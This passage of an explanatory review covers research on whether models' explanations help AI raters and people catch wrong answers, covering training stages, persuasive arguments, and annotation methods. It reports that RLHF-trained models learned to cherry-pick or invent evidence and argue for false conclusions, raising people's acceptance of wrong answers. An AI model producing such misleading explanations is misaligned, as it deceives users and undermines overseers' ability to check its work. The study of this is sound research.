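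If the raters answer immediately both times, the explanations add about 30 points. That figure is probably too high, because half the answers came from groups in which a first judgement had been wrong.

The amount of reasoning also affects the balanced score, because the first judgement determines which group an answer is in. A rater who thinks longer may find an error without the explanation's help. Having raters judge the answer twice without the explanation, with the same amounts of reasoning, would show how much of a score above 0.5 comes from the extra thought.

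### What explanations do to AI raters

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI raters on questions about images, including charts and medical scans. The researchers kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
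| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

All three kinds of explanation made the raters more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) did not clearly change.

The raters responded to whether the text supported the particular answer. Generic text that looked like an explanation made them slightly less willing to accept the answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much less willing. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques but were no more effective on average than a plain justification.

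Knowing the subject only partly protected raters from persuasive arguments. On a separate set of easy questions, the raters' own answers were 93.2% accurate, but persuasive arguments still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

The raters' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points in the main test because they also accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting judgements of right and wrong answers separately, along with the cut-off and d′. The balanced score gives wrong answers half the weight, but a change in it could still come from either the cut-off or d′.

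Results from one AI rater may not apply to another. With plain justifications, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 17.7% of the wrong answers, down from 40.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5%, up from 28.1%. Zhu and colleagues average over three raters, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Training that makes explanations more convincing

Developers usually train a base model further in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example responses, and preference optimisation trains it to give responses that people or other models prefer. Zhu and colleagues scored explanations from each stage of two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

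| Stage | Model's accuracy | Wrong, accepted at first | Wrong, rejected at first | Right, rejected at first | Right, accepted at first | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| Preference optimisation | 82.2% | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
| Final version | 88.2% | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

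After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu's accuracy rose by another 22 points while its balanced score fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that post-training (all stages after the base model) leaves verifiability unchanged or lowers it.

Their figures only partly support this. On all four benchmarks where they tested the training stages, the final versions of both models scored higher than the base models. On every one except GSM8K, the final versions also scored higher than the versions with only supervised fine-tuning, by 0.022 to 0.046.

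The results for preference optimisation are more consistent. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, it made raters more likely to accept an answer they had first rejected once they read the explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

For Tulu on GSM8K, raters caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first, but only 60.2% after preference optimisation. They also accepted more of the right answers. Among the answers they had accepted at first, d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed (2.27 before and 2.25 after). This looks like a shift in the raters' cut-off for accepting an answer rather than a loss of information, but more errors still get through.

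The wrong answers also change between stages. As Tulu gets more questions right, its remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where a rater would struggle with any explanation.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing how often people accepted wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form of preference optimisation.

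"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes an experiment in which people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, given the model's argument for it. After one form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With a more general reward based on users' preferences between chatbots, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before the training.

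The trained models learned to cherry-pick evidence, invent it, or build consistent arguments for false conclusions. They were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different now. But the readers were people, so this is better evidence of harm to users than the scores from AI raters.

### More accurate models and harder errors

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower balanced scores, for example on GSM8K and the academic benchmark MMLU.

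| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K balanced score | MMLU accuracy | MMLU balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 56.3% | 0.654 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 62.4% | 0.629 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 62.8% | 0.648 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 71.6% | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 83.3% | 0.563 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 77.1% | 0.590 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 71.2% | 0.639 |

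Wrong answers account for most of the difference. OLMo2's explanations led raters to reject 46.9% of the wrong GSM8K answers they had first accepted, while DeepSeek's led them to reject only 7.3%. A shift in the cut-off can't explain all of this gap, because d′ within the answers first accepted was also higher for OLMo2 (1.70) than for DeepSeek (0.91).

The stronger models' explanations may hide errors better, but the errors themselves may also be harder to find. The raters are small models, and a question that Grok-4 gets wrong may well be too hard for GPT-4.1-mini too. A low balanced score could therefore mean that the raters were too weak. Some of the few remaining errors could also be mistakes in the answer key, like those that Meyer and colleagues found in TriviaQA. If the key marks a right answer as wrong, a good explanation of that answer will count as misleading.

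Small groups make the scores of accurate models unstable. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of its MATH500 answers right, which leaves at most eight wrong answers out of 500 problems. Those answers make up two of the four groups and determine half the score. If each of these two groups had four answers, judging one answer differently would change that group's figure by 0.25 and the balanced score by about 0.06.

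On MATH500, Llama4-Maverick was a clear exception to the trend. It was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest balanced score of the seven models, 0.833. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still give verifiable explanations, at least on this benchmark.

### Style alone does not help

A developer could rewrite the explanation without changing the answer. Zhu and colleagues tried three styles: numbered steps, formal and precise language, and a shorter text without repetition. On GSM8K, every style lowered the balanced score for all three models tested, by up to 0.080. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

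Choosing among several responses did not reliably help either. The researchers drew five responses to each question and tried eight ways of choosing one, such as by length or the model's confidence. On MATH500, choosing the response the model rated most likely to be true raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy by 4 points but lowered its balanced score by 0.050.

People may benefit more from a better format than AI raters do. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people judged reasoning more accurately with interactive explanations than with ordinary step-by-step text, and an interactive graph helped them find the exact step with the error. These interfaces had playback controls and problem summaries that let people focus on the relevant steps. An AI rater receives the whole text at once, so a test with AI raters could easily miss this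 advantage.

### Adding information to the explanation

Two of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tested did raise the balanced score, and both add information that the original explanation lacked.

In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with other responses to the same question, noting where they agree and differ and which steps look doubtful. It then rewrites the explanation to point out those doubts, without changing the final answer. If some of the other responses to the syrup question converted 44 pounds to 20 kilograms, the model might add a warning that the original used 44 as if it were kilograms.

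In Oracle-rephrase, a model lists the claims in the explanation, and a separate, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then inserts a visible note after every doubtful claim. The table gives the change in the balanced score.

| Method and benchmark | Llama3.1-8B | Tulu3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
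| Reflect-and-rephrase, GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MMLU | +0.036 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

Reflect-and-rephrase worked on mathematics, where two conflicting calculations can't both be right and a model can often find the step that went wrong. The method needs extra responses but no outside knowledge. On factual questions, a model comparing several versions of a claim may be unable to tell which is true. Like checking for agreement between samples, the method also misses a mistake that every response repeats.

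Oracle-rephrase worked on factual questions because the checker supplied knowledge that the small models lacked. The raters still missed many errors. With notes on Llama's MMLU explanations, they rejected about 51% of the wrong answers they had accepted at first, up from 29%.

A user with access to the stronger model could also ask it the original question directly. Comparing this approach with reading the annotated explanation would show whether the notes add anything beyond the stronger model's own answer. The method would be more useful if the fact-checker could consult a source that no model has memorised, such as the label on the syrup.

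The exact size of these gains is uncertain. For the final version of Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, the published balanced score without rewriting is 0.757, 0.788 or 0.839, depending on the experiment. That range is about as wide as the largest gain in the table, so comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

### Why confidence wording helped people but not AI raters

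Zhu and colleagues also tried matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. They ranked responses by confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. They measured confidence in three ways: the likelihood of the response, the model's stated confidence, and the probability the model assigned to its answer being correct.

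If the confidence had been informative enough, hedging only some of the responses should have given the highest balanced score. But in most cases, hedging all or none of them scored best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that matching the wording to the model's confidence clearly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The results may conflict partly because Steyvers and colleagues asked for a probability, while Zhu and colleagues asked for a yes or no. Suppose a reader gives every answer a 90% chance of being right, and hedging lowers this to 60% for the wrong answers only. The reader's probabilities then separate right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the reader would still say yes to every answer, which gives a balanced score of 0.5.

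The models' confidence may also have been less useful in Zhu and colleagues' study than in the experiments with people. In the experiments with people, it was fairly informative, and the questions covered a wide range of confidence levels. Zhu and colleagues tested small models on standard benchmarks and concluded that the models often failed to detect their own errors.

The human readers also knew less than an AI rater often does. Most people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues knew little about the topics, so "I am not sure" may have been the best evidence they had. An AI rater can often evaluate the answer itself, and the balanced score credits an explanation only for what it adds to that first judgement.

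*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the AI raters it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against phrases expressing certainty or doubt, especially doubt. This bias could explain why hedging every response sometimes worked best. If a rater accepts too many wrong answers, making every explanation sound unsure can make the rater stricter, even though the hedging doesn't show which answers are wrong.

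A study could separate the effect of who is rating from the effect of what they are asked by having people and AI raters give both a probability and a yes/no verdict on the same hedged explanations. The test would need models that are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.
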